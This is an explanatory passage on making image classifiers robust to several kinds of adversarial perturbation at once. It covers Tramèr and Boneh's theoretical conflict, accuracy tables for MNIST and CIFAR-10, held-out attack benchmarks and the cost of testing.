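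*S2O* (2026) adds a penalty on the network's weights to Jiang and Singh's method from *RAMP* (2024), and reports the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets. One set limits ℓ∞ changes to 2/255 and the other to 8/255, so even results from the same paper can measure robustness to changes of different sizes.

The choice among existing methods of training on multiple attacks may matter little for average scores. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), six such methods had average accuracies between 52.9% and 54.0% under norm-bounded attacks on CIFAR-10. Their clean accuracy ranged from 82.9% to 85.3%.

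### Can resistance to two kinds of change conflict?

Tramèr and Boneh proved that it can, using a simple artificial task. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, one strong feature x₀ and d weak features:

x₀ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₁, …, x_d each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = α/√d

A weak feature is almost useless alone, but the sum of all of them predicts the label well. If d is 10,000 and α is 2, then η is 0.02. The sum has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time.

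An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.04, can shift every weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy. This reverses the sum but hardly affects x₀. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip x₀ but can move the sum by at most 2. A classifier therefore resists the ℓ∞ attacker if it relies on x₀ and the ℓ1 attacker if it relies on the sum.

No classifier can do well against both attacks. After the ℓ∞ attack, an example with label +1 has a strong feature that is +1 with probability p and weak features with a mean of −η. An example with label −1 starts with a strong feature that is −1 with probability p. The ℓ1 attack flips that feature, so it becomes +1 with probability p, and the weak features again have a mean of −η. The two kinds of example therefore have the same feature distribution but opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the labels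 swapped, so the average error over the two attacks is at least 50%.

The proof assumes that every useful feature is vulnerable to one of the attacks and that the attack budgets are large enough. A useful feature that neither attack could corrupt would remove the conflict. With an ℓ1 budget below 1, the attacker couldn't change the sign of x₀, so a classifier using only that sign would be as accurate under both attacks as p allows. Tramèr and Boneh accept that real data are far more complicated than this task.

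### What happens on real images?

Tramèr and Boneh then trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The MNIST budgets were 0.3 in ℓ∞, 10 in ℓ1 and 2 in ℓ2. The CIFAR-10 budgets were 4/255 in ℓ∞ and about 7.8 in ℓ1.

| Images and training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ only | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
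| MNIST, ℓ1 only | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 only | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| MNIST, average | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| MNIST, worst case | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | not tested | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | not tested | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, average | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | not tested | 59.4% |
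| CIFAR-10, worst case | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | not tested | 61.1% |

If the norms didn't conflict, one network could match each specialist in its own norm. Its union accuracy could then be as high as the lowest specialist's score, which is 71.8% on MNIST and 66.2% on CIFAR-10. The best combined networks fell short of that by 19 points on MNIST and 5 points on CIFAR-10.

Part of the MNIST gap comes from gradient masking. To resist ℓ∞ attacks, the networks learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, so the gradient is zero until an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack pushes a pixel over the threshold. The gradient-based attacks used in training therefore missed perturbations that gradient-free attacks later found.

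Later models support a trade-off but not a strict conflict. Maini and colleagues' MSD network reached 58.4% union accuracy on MNIST, about 11 points below the limit set by their own specialists. On CIFAR-10, it reached 48.0% under ℓ∞ attacks, close to the ℓ∞-trained network's 50.7%, and it beat the ℓ2-trained network under ℓ2 attacks. *Robust CurveMoE* then improved on MSD in every norm and on clean images, which means that much of the earlier shortfall came from the training methods rather than an unavoidable conflict.

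### Can a defence overfit a longer list of attacks?

Critics of broader tests can point out that any finite list of attacks encourages defences that work only against those attacks. The falling scores of Kang and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained networks show this happening with a single norm, and testing three norms might only delay the problem.

Holding some attack types out of training measures this kind of overfitting directly. Kaufmann and colleagues forbid training on their eight main attacks and provide the other eleven for tuning. On their CIFAR-10 version of the test, a network trained on three norms with a method called Meta Noise Generation scored 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for an ℓ∞-trained network. (The paper's main text compares it with 21.4%, but the appendix lists that figure for an ℓ2-trained network.)

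Extra data may explain much of this gain. The three-norm network's clean accuracy was 88.9%, which suggests it was the version trained with extra data. MultiRobustBench lists that version at 88.87% and the one without extra data at 81.45%. Another network in Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations but with a synthetic dataset 1,000 times the size of CIFAR-10, scored 51.5%. Stimberg and colleagues also found that robustness carried over only partially when they trained on 19 alterations and tested on three others.

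Held-out tests have limits too. Once a test is public, designers can choose the method that scores best on it, even if they never train on its attacks. A good score is also weak evidence of robustness to perturbations shaped unlike those in the test, such as a compact patch with arbitrary content.

Attackers can also combine the types of perturbation on a list. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker use a fraction of one type's budget and the remaining fraction of another's. For a linear classifier, mixing two norms gains the attacker nothing, because the combined effect is a weighted average of the two separate effects and can't exceed the larger one. On CIFAR-10, mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ changes with small rotations and shifts lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

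### Which additions are worth their cost?

The time needed to train by averaging or by taking the worst case grows in proportion to the number of attack types. With three norms, each attack step needs three gradients per image. MSD needs one gradient and three extra loss measurements, which is faster because a gradient takes longer to compute than a loss. Meta Noise Generation picks one norm at random for each image, so its attacks take about as long as those for a single norm.

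Broader testing can take less computation than the number of attacks suggests. Kaufmann and colleagues' eight ImageNet attacks take a total of 740 gradient steps per image, fewer than the 1,900 AutoAttack takes on an image it fails to break, although their searches are also weaker. To measure union accuracy, a tester needs to run each new attack only on images that have withstood all the earlier ones. For Maini and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained network, an ℓ1 attack run after the ℓ∞ test would need to cover only about half of the images. Separate scores for each norm still require running every attack on every correctly classified image.

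MultiRobustBench takes far more computation, with 180 combinations of attack and strength. To save time, it uses only two of AutoAttack's four attacks and searches for the weakest strength that fools the model on each image, which takes about five runs per attack type instead of 20. Dai and colleagues still found it too slow for large networks and for ImageNet.

For an ℓ∞-trained model, the best test to add first is a strong ℓ1 attack, which exposed nearly all of the union loss in both CIFAR-10 studies, followed by small rotations and shifts. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but only 8.9% under rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels. An undefended network kept 5.9% under the same attack. ℓ2 attacks add much less.

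Testing priorities differ for a model trained on several norms. The MSD network's union accuracy was only one point below its ℓ∞ accuracy, so more norm tests would reveal little, and the same computation is better used to test warping or rotation. If physical attacks are a concern, a patch test designed against the model itself should come first, because neither MultiRobustBench nor the eight-attack score includes one.
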